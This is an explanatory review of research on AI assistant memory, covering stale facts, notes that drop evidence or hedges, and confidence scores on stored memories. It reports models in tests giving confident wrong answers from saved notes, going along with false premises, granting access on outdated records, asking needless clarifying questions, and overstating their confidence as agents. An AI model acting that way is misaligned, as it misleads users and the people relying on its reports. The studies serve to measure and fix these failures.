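A system that looks for outdated assumptions can also find them where there are none. The full version rewrote 80% of answers in conversations without any conflict, mostly by adding a question such as whether the user still cycles. AI judges considered most of these questions unnecessary. A more cautious version, which rewrites an answer only to correct it, changed 3% of these answers and still scored 72.3% on STALE. Sun and He recommend this version where needless questions would annoy users. The method brought no significant gain on a harder set of 120 scenarios, so neither version is a general solution yet.

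### Would a person agree that the fact has changed?

The broken leg is a clear case, but some scenarios are debatable. In one of Chao and colleagues' examples, a user says they have got used to the pace of life in Portland, and later says that the dry heat drove a bark scorpion indoors and they found it in their boot. The intended conclusion is that the user no longer lives in Portland, but they could be on holiday or staying with relatives. The definition of an implied change requires the new statement to rule out the old belief, and finding a scorpion only makes that belief less likely.

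A sensible assistant would probably ask whether the user had moved. The scoring partly allows for this, since a direct answer passes if it recognises that the old fact may be out of date. The scoring is stricter for advice, where a cautious answer can fail for being vague. Some of the gap between same-attribute and knock-on changes may therefore come from reasonable doubt about the scenario.

Models aren't very good at asking users to clarify, however. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on personal memories that conflict and can't be reconciled. The models were better at noticing and explaining the conflict than at asking about it or expressing suitable confidence.

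A more serious problem is that every scenario in STALE contains a change. A system that answered "that may no longer be true" about every old fact would do very well on both direct and false-premise questions. STALE has no scenarios in which the man's leg is fine and the right answer is to recommend the bike, so the scores don't measure how often CUPMEM discards facts that are still true. CUPMEM scores high on these two kinds of question and low on advice, as would a system that treats facts as outdated too often, although its 75% on advice with a larger model counts against that explanation.

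The dialogues are also artificial. Language models wrote them, and the surrounding sessions come from other simulated users. In real conversations, a man with a broken leg would probably mention it again when he asked about crutches or physiotherapy, but the filter removed such follow-ups, which makes the test harder than real use. Each scenario also contains only one change, while real users' circumstances can change repeatedly or gradually. The scores therefore don't show how often assistants miss implied changes in practice.

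The AI judge is a smaller concern. Chao and colleagues compared its verdicts on 240 answers with human ones, and the two matched on 95.8%. Most disagreements were about advice, where the judge rejected 7 of the 42 answers that people accepted and accepted none that people rejected. If it was equally strict on all the advice answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 71% on advice should be nearer 85%, and CUPMEM's 32% nearer 38%. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the benchmark's questions, which could have given it an advantage over other models, though nobody has measured this.

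### Belief or politeness?

A model that plans a cycle route for a man with a broken leg may be relying on the outdated assumption that he can still cycle, or it may just be doing what it was asked. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results on same-attribute changes fit the second explanation, since it recognised 92% of the changes when asked directly but objected to only 30% of the false premises. LightMem's results fit it too. Its searches found the new evidence equally often for direct and false-premise questions, but when they found it, the model still failed 56% of the direct questions and 99% of the false-premise ones, so the wording of the question must account for much of the difference.

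Going along with the premise is sometimes reasonable. In one of Chao and colleagues' examples, a user who has broken his leg asks for a maintenance plan because he rides a bike every day. He may still want the bike looked after. He also asks after the injury, so a model could take "rides a bike every day" to mean that he has recovered.

The judge in *PACMI* also marks separately whether an answer explicitly corrects an outdated premise. An answer that suggested a taxi without mentioning the bike would pass for not relying on the old memory but fail for not correcting the premise.

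The man gets a cycle route in both cases, but the distinction matters for the remedy. If models register the change but default to agreeing with the user, an instruction to check the assumptions in a question might fix much of the problem without a new memory system. CUPMEM includes such a check, so some of its improvement on false-premise questions, from 0% to more than 75%, may come from the check rather than from better records. Chao and colleagues didn't test GPT-4o-mini with the instruction alone. They also didn't ask follow-up questions after failures, such as asking a model that had just recommended a cycle route whether the user was able to ride.

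## Notes that keep the conclusion but lose the evidence and the doubt

A man who is given a cycle route despite his broken leg can object, but whether the assistant can correct the mistake depends on what information it still has. Within the same conversation, it has everything they both said, but in a later session it may have only a short note that records a conclusion without the reasons for it. Kwon (2026), in *Reclaim Evaluation*, tested what happens when a user points out an error and the assistant has only such a note.

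### A total that nobody can recheck

One of Kwon's problems is a shopping bill for 7 notebooks at $4 and 9 pens at $2. A remark in the conversation wrongly gives the cost of the pens as $27, and the model uses this figure in the total.

| Item | Correct | In the conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 notebooks at $4 | $28 | $28 |
| 9 pens at $2 | $18 | $27 |
| Total | $46 | $55 |

The system then saves one sentence, which gives the total before tax as $55. In the next session, the user says that the pens subtotal is wrong and asks for the corrected total. The model needs to take out the wrong subtotal and put in the right one:

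55 − 27 + 18 = 46

The note contains only the first of these numbers. Keeping the $27 as well would not be enough, because the model could then work out that the notebooks cost $28 but not what the pens should have cost. If the note listed the items and prices, the model could add up the bill again without the old total.

The same applies to a conclusion that was right when the system saved it. If notebooks go up to $5, the model can work out the new total of $53 from the list of items, but not from a note with only "$46". The note "the 9:15 is the best train for visiting her sister" doesn't show that it depends on the sister living in Leeds, so the model may not update it after learning that the sister has moved to York.

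### Same length, different contents

Kwon's experiment has four steps:

1. A model works on a problem that contains a planted wrong figure, and commits to the wrong answer over several turns.
2. A program writes a note about the session. The note contains the conclusion, or the items without the conclusion, or the conclusion plus enough neutral filler to make it at least as long as the list of items.
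3. In a new session, the model gets only the note and a correction that names the error without giving the answer.
4. The model succeeds if it gives exactly the right answer.

The table shows the arithmetic results for notes that kept only the conclusion, from 96 runs with Llama 3.1 8B and 24 with Grok 4.3.

| Note | Llama 3.1 8B | Grok 4.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conclusion | 0% | 0% |
| Conclusion and filler | 0% | 0% |
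| Items | 99% | 100% |

The padded notes rule out length as the explanation. Kwon says the zeros follow from the definition, because no model can add up prices it doesn't have.

The result was less absolute for logic puzzles because their conclusion-only notes sometimes still included a damaged clue. With these notes, Grok solved 42% to 50% of the puzzles after the correction, well above the 12% it solved by guessing from the possible answers. Llama solved 5% to 16%, no better than by guessing. With the full clues in the note, Grok solved more than 90% and Llama just under 80%.

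A model can also fail to correct an error when it still has the evidence, which is a different problem from having lost the evidence. With the whole conversation in its context, Llama's success rate at fixing the arithmetic fell from 79% after one turn to 50% after eight when the user named the error, and from 42% to 4% when the user said only that something was wrong.

### A wrong note compared with an empty one

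If the evidence is gone, the best the model can do is say so. Kwon tested whether models did this by comparing the conclusion-only note with an empty one, and repeated the test with an answer field that required a number.

| Model | Empty note, wrong value | Wrong total saved, wrong value | Wrong total saved, number required, same total returned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek Chat | 3% | 86% | Not tested |
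| Qwen 2.5 7B | 54% | 93% | Not tested |
| Grok 4.3 | 0% | 57% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 17% | 49% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 0% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

With an empty note, Llama and Grok always abstained. With the wrong total saved, Llama gave a wrong value in 17% of cases and Grok in 57%. Accuracy was zero both times, so the harm lies entirely in replacing "I can't tell" with a wrong figure. (This differs from the TEPA experiments, where stale memory cost the agent successes that it would have had without one.)

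The comparison somewhat favors the empty note because, as Kwon concedes, a model with nothing to repeat can hardly do anything but abstain. But a memory system can save either an unsupported total or nothing, and for questions like these, saving nothing was never worse.

Grok was the only model whose wrong answers all repeated the saved total. The saved total made up 59% of Llama's wrong answers, 45% of DeepSeek's and 38% of Qwen's, and the rest were new wrong numbers. For these three models, part of the effect seems to be that seeing any total encourages them to answer.

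Four of the eight models, including the cheap GPT-4o-mini and Claude Opus 4.8, abstained every time in free text, so size doesn't explain the difference. GPT-4o-mini's result is less certain than the others, because in a control run in the same paper it answered wrongly 29% of the time with the usual random variation in output and 0% without it.

### Forms that leave no room for doubt

Software often asks a model to fill in a form instead of writing a sentence. When the form had a total field that accepted only a number, the four models that had abstained in free text returned the saved wrong total in 72% to 100% of cases. When the note was empty, no model returned that total. The models mostly invented other numbers, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 still refused about half the time.

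An invented total is also wrong, so the form causes errors with either note. But the inherited total does more harm in one respect. It agrees with anything else the system has derived from it, so it is less likely than an invented total to look out of place.

Allowing the word "INSUFFICIENT" in the field solved the problem for every model tested except Llama. Grok's wrong answers fell from 57% to zero, while Llama's rose from 17% to 48%. The share of confident errors therefore depends partly on the answer format, so a figure for how often a model "admits ignorance" means little unless the format is also reported.

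A model can also put its warning where software doesn't read it. Kwon repeated the test on dialogues from MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations about bookings, with notes that kept a wrong time. Claude Opus 4.8 put the wrong time on its answer line in 49% of cases and marked it as unverified in all of those cases. A person would see the warning, but a program that extracts the time would book the wrong train. When the note contained no time, Opus never gave a wrong one.

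In a third test, the models acted as customer-service agents and had to exchange an item using a note that no longer included the customer's requirements. When they could transfer the case to a person, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 always did, and Grok 4.3 did in 93% of runs. When Kwon removed that option, GPT-5.4 made the wrong exchange in 79% of runs and Grok in 92%. Opus did so in only 4% and usually refused to act. The smaller models mostly made the wrong exchange even when they could have transferred the case.

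This test used only 12 cases, and it didn't reproduce the advantage of an empty note. Llama 3.2 3B made a wrong exchange in 92% of runs with no note. The test still supports the design rule that any form a model fills in from memory should accept "unknown" or offer a way to ask someone.

### Saving sources before conclusions

Kwon proposes saving the material a model needs to work out a conclusion, and saving the conclusion only if there is room. In the main experiment, a program wrote the notes with the relevant facts already identified. A practical system has to find those facts in a conversation, and does less well. When Llama 3.1 8B was prompted to include the source material in its notes, models reading them recovered the right answer in 49% to 88% of cases, depending on the task and the reading model.

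Much of this shortfall came from the note-writer. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 both wrote and read the notes, it corrected all 32 arithmetic problems. But it also corrected 91% of them using an ordinary running summary it had written, so a strong model may keep most of the evidence without special instructions.

Using a stronger model to write the notes didn't fix every design. Mem0, which extracts separate facts, allowed corrections in only 9% to 12% of arithmetic cases. It had saved the prices, but each memory also contained an average of 38 numbers that had never appeared in the conversation. Some were correct calculations and others were made up. In a smaller test, replacing Llama with Sonnet as the extractor increased the number of such figures from about 26 to 32.

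Recognising which detail matters is the hardest part. In another of Kwon's tests, a dollar amount depended on a dull rule, such as a rate or an exemption, mentioned among about 25 turns of more eye-catching conversation. Llama summarised the session and GPT-4o-mini answered from the summary. As the permitted length shrank, the success rate with ordinary summaries fell from 46% to zero, and at worst GPT-4o-mini repeated the wrong amount in 39% of cases. When Llama was asked to keep whatever someone would need to recompute the answer, the success rate stayed between 56% and 82%.

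Saving sources can also lead to errors. If a bill has sixteen items and the note has room for only fifteen, the model can add up the fifteen and present the result as the total. Claude Opus 4.8 did this in all 96 cases where the list was incomplete. This mistake may be harder to notice than a wrong conclusion saved without its evidence, because the total is newly calculated and matches the listed items.

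Adding a line such as "15 of 16 items kept" led Opus to mention the gap or abstain in 94 of the 96 cases, but Llama did so in only six. A check that doesn't rely on the reader worked better. Before saving the note, a program recomputes the answer from it and compares the result with the answer from the full list. This check flagged all 456 shortened lists. It suits bills and other calculations, but few personal memories have an answer that a program can recompute.

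Whether the note should also include the conclusion depends on the model. Llama corrected 95% of the arithmetic problems when the note had both the items and the conclusion, compared with 100% when it had only the items. Claude Sonnet and Opus corrected all of them either way. Keeping both also means the model doesn't have to repeat a long calculation. If the system keeps conversations and the model can open them, the note can instead contain the conclusion and a pointer to the original conversation. Kwon points out that the problem doesn't arise in that case, because nothing has been lost.

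Users without such a system can supply the missing evidence themselves. Asking "Are you sure?" never helped when the note held only the conclusion, but always led to a correct recalculation when the note held the items on the bill. Giving the correct total worked every time with Llama and Sonnet, but Opus accepted it in 22% of cases and otherwise declined to answer. This is cautious, but would annoy a user who had added up the bill correctly.

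One lost subtotal can also make later notes wrong. Kwon had models keep a running total over eight purchases, carrying only the latest note from each step to the next. An error planted in the first purchase made about seven of the eight totals wrong, while the same chain without it had no mistakes. Saving the items made corrections possible at the end of short chains, but by eight purchases the list exceeded the 200-character limit, and no correction succeeded.

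It is uncertain how often real memories have a compact source, meaning a short list of facts that fully determines the answer. A bill has one, but a conclusion such as "she would be happier in a smaller company" may rest on remarks spread over months. Kwon asked two language models to judge whether each of 100 ordinary assistant conversations had a compact source. One model found a compact source in 22% of them, and the other in 78%. Both found compact sources more often in records of agents carrying out tasks.

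### When a remark becomes a standing fact

Consolidation can remove doubt as well as evidence. It can drop phrases like "I think", "someone told me" or "last I heard" because the aim is to write short, self-contained facts. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) studied what a later reader does with the resulting notes.

In one experiment, Alice becomes an administrator of a computer system and later loses the role. Two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, saved sessions that mentioned her promotion among other matters, and an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 used the saved memory to decide whether to grant her requests for access. When the session also mentioned that she had lost the role, both products updated the record, and the agent made no wrong grants in 16 decisions. When she lost the role in a session that the products never saw, the agent wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests with mem0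 and 12 of 16 with LangMem.

This is another case of the silent drift that Ren and Zhang describe. A more careful record couldn't have included the later change, but its date and source would have given the agent a reason to check.

Kwon's claim that the stored fact carries no trace of its age is only partly true of the examples in the paper. Mem0 dated Alice's promotion to "around June 19, 2026", so the agent had a date to consider. LangMem wrote that she was promoted "last week", which a reader can't date without knowing when the system saved the sentence.

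### What different wordings do

Kwon tested the effect of wording separately from the effect of storage by putting different versions of the same false claim directly into the prompts of five models. Alice's real role allowed her only to view files. The table shows the share of all requests that each model wrongly granted.

| Claim in memory | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
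| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alice is an admin | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Alice is reportedly an admin | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 68% |
| Alice is probably an admin | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
| Rumor has it that Alice is an admin | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Recorded as an admin, never verified | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 81% figures are identical because every model granted everything that an administrator may do, so the figure reflects the mix of requests. Naming a source for the flat claim, such as "a user states", made almost no difference except with Haiku, whose wrong grants fell to 47%. Hedging the claim usually did make a difference, with "reportedly" the main exception, so removing a hedge from a note can change what an agent does.

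The models' explanations suggest two reasons for that exception. GPT-4o-mini and Llama each granted access in 19 cases where the memory contained the word "reportedly", and neither treated the word as a sign of doubt. Sonnet also granted access in 19 cases, but in 18 of them it pointed out that the memory was unverified. A model's written explanation may not reflect how it reached its decision, but Sonnet's explanations at least show that a model can notice a doubt without acting on it.

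Kwon ran the same comparison with an agent that approves expenses. Flat wording again led to overspending, but hedges were less effective. GPT-4o-mini treated "probably around" a certain amount exactly like a firm figure, and became cautious only when the memory included a note that nobody had reconciled the amount.

### Labels, distrust and a second source

A system could keep the flat claim and attach a warning label. Kwon tested a label that marked the figure or role as coming from an earlier, unchecked record. In the access task, it reduced wrong grants from 77% to 18% with Sonnet and to 33% with Haiku. Llama's wrong grants fell only to 71%, and GPT-4o-mini's and Qwen's didn't change. The results for expenses were similar, except that the label roughly halved Llama's errors.

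Kwon concludes that a note should express doubt in the claim itself, because a model can ignore a label beside a confident statement. The evidence for this is mixed. The wording "Recorded as an admin, never verified" stopped GPT-4o-mini and Qwen completely, although they ignored a label with nearly the same warning. The exact wording or the surrounding prompt may matter as much as whether the warning is part of the claim.

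A stronger instruction told the agents that the memory was unreliable and that they should refer any decision depending on it to a person. Wrong decisions almost disappeared. But when Kwon gave the same instruction with a correct memory, all five models referred every request, including those they should have granted. They were following the instruction, since every decision in the task depended on the memory. The result therefore shows less about the models than about blanket warnings, which apply to correct and incorrect memories alike.

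When the agent could also consult a staff directory, the three models tested wrongly approved no requests, approved the legitimate ones and referred none to a person. This held even when the false memory was worded as a plain fact. The directory was always right, so the test doesn't show what happens when both the memory and the directory are out of date.

### Does consolidation really remove hedges?

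The remarks that Kwon used to test mem0 and LangMem are weak evidence about whether notes lose a speaker's doubt, because most of them express none. "FYI Alice got bumped up to admin yesterday" is casual but not tentative, so saving it as a fact doesn't misrepresent the speaker's confidence.

A small test examined how Zep, which stores facts as links between people and things, handles real hedges. Zep never turned "probably an admin" into an unhedged fact in 12 cases, but it recorded a promotion introduced with "rumor has it" as fact in 11 of 12. It also kept the original sentence, so the doubt was still stored, but a search could return the unhedged version alone.

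In *FACTWASH*, Kwon (2026) built a program that compares each saved memory with its source and flags lost hedges, attributions and dates. It flagged five of eight memories that mem0 had made from hedged hearsay. Eight cases are too few to give a reliable rate, especially since about a quarter of the program's flags on real memories are false alarms. Among faulty memories, such losses accounted for 55% of the faults in those from conversational hearsay but only 7% in those from business email. These figures suggest that the problem mainly affects gossip, guesses and second-hand news.

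Research summaries provide independent evidence. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) examined 4,900 summaries by ten models. They counted a conclusion as broad if it dropped a quantity, turned a past result into a general truth in the present tense, or turned a finding into a recommendation. In summaries of full medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high for the models as for human experts.

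Changing the tense of a research finding is similar to what happens to personal memories. "The patients improved" becomes "patients improve", and "Alice was an admin in June" becomes "Alice is an admin". Both the original and the present-tense version sound reasonable, but only the original shows when and for whom the statement held.

Peters and Chin-Yee found that telling ChatGPT-4o to avoid inaccuracies didn't make its summaries of medical abstracts more cautious. Of 100 abstracts, 20 contained broad conclusions, compared with 65 of the summaries when the prompt was a simple request and 80 when it also warned against inaccuracies. Summaries from the three Claude models didn't differ significantly from the original abstracts. The figures don't transfer directly to current memory systems, because Peters and Chin-Yee measured how broad the conclusions were, not whether summaries kept the hedges,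 and the newest models they tested date from March 2025.

Sometimes the original answer expressed no doubt for the notes to preserve. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) measured how often models hedge without being asked, and reports that they did not hedge in 75% of their wrong answers. If an assistant states a guess without a hedge in March, even a perfect transcript will make it look like an established fact in October.

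### Writing doubt so that it survives

The simplest remedy is to tell the note-writer to keep words such as "probably" and "a user mentioned". When Kwon did this, wrong grants based on hearsay fell from 45% to 10%, and referrals to a person rose from 35% to 70%. The notes still recorded confident statements as confident, and the agent still acted on them.

Notes may go through several rounds of shortening, however. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, compared two ways of writing the same doubt before a model compressed the notes. One was an aside in brackets. The other gave the source and the degree of certainty their own labelled lines, which for Alice might read:

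- Claim: Alice is an administrator
- Source: a colleague
- Certainty: rumor

When Claude Haiku 4.5 compressed notes on 60 claims, a reader could still recognise the doubt in 30% of the labelled notes and 14% of the bracketed ones. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 56% and 41%. A repeat on Haiku, with 60 new claims and a prediction published in advance, found almost the same difference between labelled and bracketed notes. Padding the bracketed notes with irrelevant text did not reliably help.

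The labelled format still lost the doubt, or the whole claim, in most of Haiku's notes. The word limits were extreme, since eight notes had to fit into 25 or 12 words, and at looser limits the effect was small. The format also worked badly when two sources disagreed, because it had only one line for the source.

This result is in some tension with the weakness of the "unverified" label. A labelled line survives compression better, but Kwon measured only whether a reader could find the doubt, not whether an agent would act on it. A system might need labelled fields for storage and a plainly tentative sentence for the model that answers, but none of these experiments tests that combination.

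StateGraph, the system that checks whether one fact depends on another, already has fields for the exact evidence behind a claim and who said it. Its extraction prompt, which Wang and colleagues print in full, also has a field for whether the person stated the claim directly, reported it, assumed it, intended it or offered it as advice. That would distinguish "I live in York" from "I'm thinking of moving to York", although StateGraph's overall scores don't show how much these fields contribute.

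### Do models defend their own answers?

An assistant may give extra weight to a saved conclusion because it reached that conclusion itself. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested this without a memory store in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. A model chose between two possible latitudes for a city, received advice supposedly from another model, and then answered again. Its first answer was either visible or replaced by "xx".

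Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when it could see its first answer and in 32.5% when it couldn't. When the advice it received contained no information, seeing its first answer also raised its confidence by about 21 percentage points. GPT-4o and o1-preview also tended to keep an answer they could see.

Two further tests make it less likely that the effect was ordinary copying or a preference for whatever text is in the context. In a task about even numbers, Gemma usually changed the visible answer when it was obviously wrong. When the prompt attributed the visible answer to a different model, the tendency to keep it disappeared, and Gemma changed the answer in 33.2% of cases when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden.

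However, in the runs where Gemma's first answer was hidden, it reduced its confidence in that answer about two and a half times as much as the stated reliability of contradicting advice justified. An assistant may therefore give a user's objection more weight than the evidence warrants, and could give up a correct memory as a result.

These results make it plausible that a note beginning "You concluded" is harder to overturn than the same note credited to another source. Kwon's conclusion-only note begins that way, but the experiment didn't include a version credited to someone else. Kumaran and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025 within a single exchange, so neither experiment shows how strongly a current assistant favours its own saved conclusions.

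Kwon's limited results on real mistakes point the other way. In nearly all the arithmetic tests, the experimenter supplied the wrong figure. In one small test, Llama made ten errors of its own on longer bills, and a note then kept only its wrong total. When the user said that something was wrong, Llama abstained all ten times, whereas it had repeated or invented a wrong value in 17% of cases with planted errors. With only ten natural errors, that difference could easily be chance. All four papers also use constructed tasks and come from Kwon, a single independent researcher, so the later ones can't serve as outside confirmation of the earlier ones.

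## Confidence scores attached to memories

Words such as "probably" can disappear when a system rewrites its notes, so some memory systems store a number with each fact instead. The note about the woman's sister might read "lives in Leeds, confidence 0.95". This number, like the percentage an assistant gives when asked how sure it is, helps only if it falls as the memory becomes less reliable.

### Two measures of calibration

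The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort answers into groups by stated confidence (90% to 100%, for instance), find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here N is the number of answers and n_b is the number in group b. An ECE of 0 means that confidence matches accuracy in every group.

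The Brier score looks at each answer separately:

Brier score = (1 / N) × Σ (p_i − y_i)²

Here p_i is the stated confidence in answer i, and y_i is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better, and stating 50% confidence in every answer scores 0.25. Unlike ECE, the Brier score also rewards giving right answers more confidence than wrong ones.

### An invented example: a year of unnoticed changes

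Suppose a system saves a large number of facts with 95% confidence, and 95% of them are true. Each month, 2% of the facts that are still true change, and nobody tells the system. (These numbers are invented.) After a year, the share of true facts is

0.95 × 0.98^12 ≈ 0.75

| | Confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 95% | 95% | 0 | 0.05 |
| After a year, confidence unchanged | 95% | 75% | 0.20 | 0.23 |
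| After a year, confidence lowered | 75% | 75% | 0 | 0.19 |

Lowering the confidence to 75% restores calibration completely, but the Brier score improves only from 0.23 to 0.19. When every fact has the same confidence, the Brier score is accuracy × (1 − accuracy) plus the square of the gap between confidence and accuracy. After a year, the first term is about 0.19 and the second, which measures overconfidence, is about 0.04. Lowering the confidence removes only the second term. The first remains because the system can't distinguish false facts from true ones. If it could identify the fifth of its facts that had changed and give them zero confidence, its score would return to about 0.05.

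Confidence scores can also have a perfect ECE and still be far off for particular kinds of facts. Suppose half of the facts, such as birthplaces, never change, and all the changes happen in the other half. After a year, 95% of the stable half and about 54% of the other half are true. Assigning 75% confidence to every fact still gives an ECE of 0, although that is about 20 points too low for the stable half and 20 points too high for the other. Using a separate confidence score for each half would lower the Brier score to about 0.15.

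*Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) fitted a curve that converts a model's stated confidence into its actual accuracy on questions it answered from built-in knowledge. This reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.618 to 0.029 without adding to the model's knowledge.

### Lowering confidence with age

Several memory systems lower confidence automatically as a fact gets older. *Springdrift* (2026), which describes a system for running agents, uses a half-life:

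confidence now = original confidence × 2^(−age / half-life)

This is the right kind of formula if facts change at a constant rate, but the result depends heavily on the half-life. Springdrift's default is 30 days, but if 2% of facts change each month, the half-life should be about 34 months. In the invented example, the 30-day setting would cut confidence to 47.5% after a month, when 93% of the facts were still true. After a year, confidence would be almost zero and the Brier score would be about 0.75, more than three times as bad as if the system had never lowered its confidence. The paper's checks cover the formula's mathematics, but not how fast facts change. The score may still be useful for giving old facts less weight, but it isn't the probability that they are true.

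Other systems use different rates for different kinds of fact, which makes more sense when memories include both birthplaces and current projects. *CAPTURE* (2026) has three rates, with half-lives of about 69, 7 and 1.5 days since the last supporting evidence. It uses the rates that worked best on validation data, which may not suit a real user's life. *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory* (2026) never reduces the weight of core facts about the user, which it calls "a policy decision rather than a measurement". Other facts decay by turns of conversation instead of days, so a note would not age if the user stayed away for six months.

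That system also slows a fact's decay each time it retrieves the fact. A fact about the user's current activities normally drops out after 46 turns, but after ten retrievals it lasts for 206. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) likewise raises confidence in an item slightly whenever the system uses it. But retrieval is poor evidence that a fact is true. If the woman asks every month for a train to her sister's, each request strengthens the Leeds note, even if her sister no longer lives there.

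*Zengram-Lite* (2026) raises a fact's confidence score when the fact is confirmed and lowers it when the fact is contradicted. Age reduces only the fact's "importance", so a note about Leeds that nobody confirms or contradicts becomes less prominent but keeps the same confidence score.

An answer may also depend on several memories of different ages. *Chronofy* (2026) lowers each supporting fact's confidence score for age, then limits the answer's confidence to the lowest of those scores. A train recommendation based on today's timetable and an address from March could then be no more certain than the address.

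Some evidence suggests that age-based decay does little for accuracy. When *Caching for the Future* (2026) removed decay rates that varied by type of fact, accuracy on facts and on staleness changed by at most 1.3 percentage points, although a separate measure of how well the system generalised to new time intervals got much worse. The small change in accuracy would be expected if age shows roughly how many facts have changed but not which ones. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* therefore combines a memory's age with its source and its consistency with other evidence.

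### A confidence error that doesn't measure accuracy

In *Beyond Downstream QA*, Toma, de Kernier and colleagues (2026) report the error in the confidence scores stored with memories. They wrote 30 fictional histories, such as a company's move to a new database, and had language models generate emails, meeting notes and other documents for each stage. They knew what the memory should contain after each document, so they could check the stored memories directly instead of judging them by the assistant's answers.

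In the tested system, a language model sets a fact's confidence score when it creates or rewrites the fact. Each confirmation adds 0.1, up to a maximum of 1, and the score never falls simply because time has passed.

The stored confidence scores differed by 0.106 on average from targets that Toma and colleagues chose. In the database history, the target is 0.9 when the system first records the company's current database, and 0.8 once the company starts evaluating alternatives. A stored confidence of 0.9 would then count as an error of 0.1 even if everything in the note was true. Toma and colleagues call the result systematic miscalibration, but it doesn't show how often facts stored with 90% confidence are correct. The average also ignores the direction of the errors, so it doesn't show whether the scores were too high or too low.

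The error is also a poor guide to whether the memory keeps up with changes:

| Type of history | Updates detected | False updates | Confidence error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty memory that a strong model could work around | 51.4% | 39.4% | 0.105 |
| Documents by several authors | 50.8% | 38.6% | 0.124 |
| Facts that change over time | 90.6% | 0% | 0.108 |
| All six types | 73.6% | 22.2% | 0.106 |

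In two types of history, the system missed about half of the real updates. When a document only confirmed a fact, the system changed the fact anyway in about 39% of cases. Its confidence error for one of the two types was 0.105, slightly lower than for facts that change over time, even though it detected nine in ten updates to those facts. The detection figures also use a lenient standard, because an update counts as detected if the relevant part of the store changed at all, even if the new content was wrong.

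To protect newer facts, the system counts a contradiction from an older document as a confirmation, which can raise confidence without good reason. If the store already contained York and the woman then uploaded an old email with the Leeds address, the York note's confidence score would rise by 0.1. York is correct, but the email is no evidence for it. Repeated statements by one person also raise confidence as much as statements by several people. Toma and colleagues tested only one memory system, in four configurations, so other systems may behave differently.

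### What a store must record

Age can't show which facts have changed, so an agent needs other information from the store. *Knowing the Store* (Mullick and Tüzün, 2026) tested what an agent needs to see before it can judge whether the store contains a record it shouldn't use. In one example, a user asks what to expect on their next trip to the Brazilian Carnival, but has already cancelled the trip. If the agent finds the plan and misses the cancellation, it will give advice about a trip that isn't happening.

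Mullick and Tüzün paired each of 148 questions with three versions of a store, so the wording of a question can't reveal the answer. For the Carnival question, the trip is still on in one version, cancelled in another and absent from the third. The agent sees only a summary of the store, which counts the active, superseded, retracted and expired entries and lists names such as "trip_plan" without their contents.

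Each model estimated the probability that the memory store held an outdated record about the question's subject. The score, called AUROC, is the chance that a random case with such a record received a higher probability than a random case without one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

| Reader | Summary names only superseded entries | Summary names all outdated entries |
| --- | --- | --- |
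| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Name matching | 0.77 | 0.88 |

"Name matching" is a simple program that compares the question with the listed names without using a language model. It did better with the complete list of names than Opus did with the partial one. The summary in the partial version gives only the number of cancelled plans, not their names.

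The real memory systems recorded much less than this. FR-Bank, which Mullick and Tüzün had built earlier, marked 5,968 of 18,936 entries as outdated, when only about 102 should have been. It also left an obsolete statement active after 72% of the changes that replaced one fact with another. On a related set of questions, Haiku scored 0.82 with an accurate summary but 0.71 with FR-Bank's own records, and GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.73 and 0.60. Mem0 overwrites old values, and its search results showed this only through an update time on 12.7% of entries.

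Mullick and Tüzün recommend keeping outdated records where possible, labelling them, and listing the names of everything superseded, retracted or expired. These steps wouldn't help with a change that nobody reports, unless the original note included an end date.

AUROC also measures something different from calibration. In the invented example, lowering every confidence from 95% to 75% fixes calibration but leaves AUROC at 0.5, because all the facts still have the same score. A model that gave every safe case a 2% chance of being a problem and every problem case a 3% chance would have a perfect AUROC but very poor calibration. Mullick and Tüzün didn't test whether better judgments about the store led to better answers.

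### Confidence during long tasks

Agents are often overconfident even when they have no old memories to mislead them. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) tested five models on shopping in a simulated store, household tasks in a text-based world and tasks on copies of real websites. The agents stated their confidence at every step, and confidence at the last step exceeded the success rate for every model, prompting method and set of tasks. GPT-5.1's expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.24 to 0.66. In one set of runs on the copied websites, it completed 19% of the tasks with an ECE of 0.61, which implies an average confidence of about 80%.

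Part of this gap may exist because the two numbers measure different things. The confidence score was meant to describe whether an action would bring the agent closer to its goal, while the success rate is the share of tasks completed. An action can help even if the agent fails later, although this difference matters less at the last step.

One of the prompting methods kept the agent's earlier confidence ratings in its history. With this method, GPT-5.1 had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) on the shopping tasks (0.26 instead of 0.48), but DeepSeek-v3.2 had a higher one (0.58 instead of 0.45). The success rates also changed, so the ratings alone may not explain either difference.

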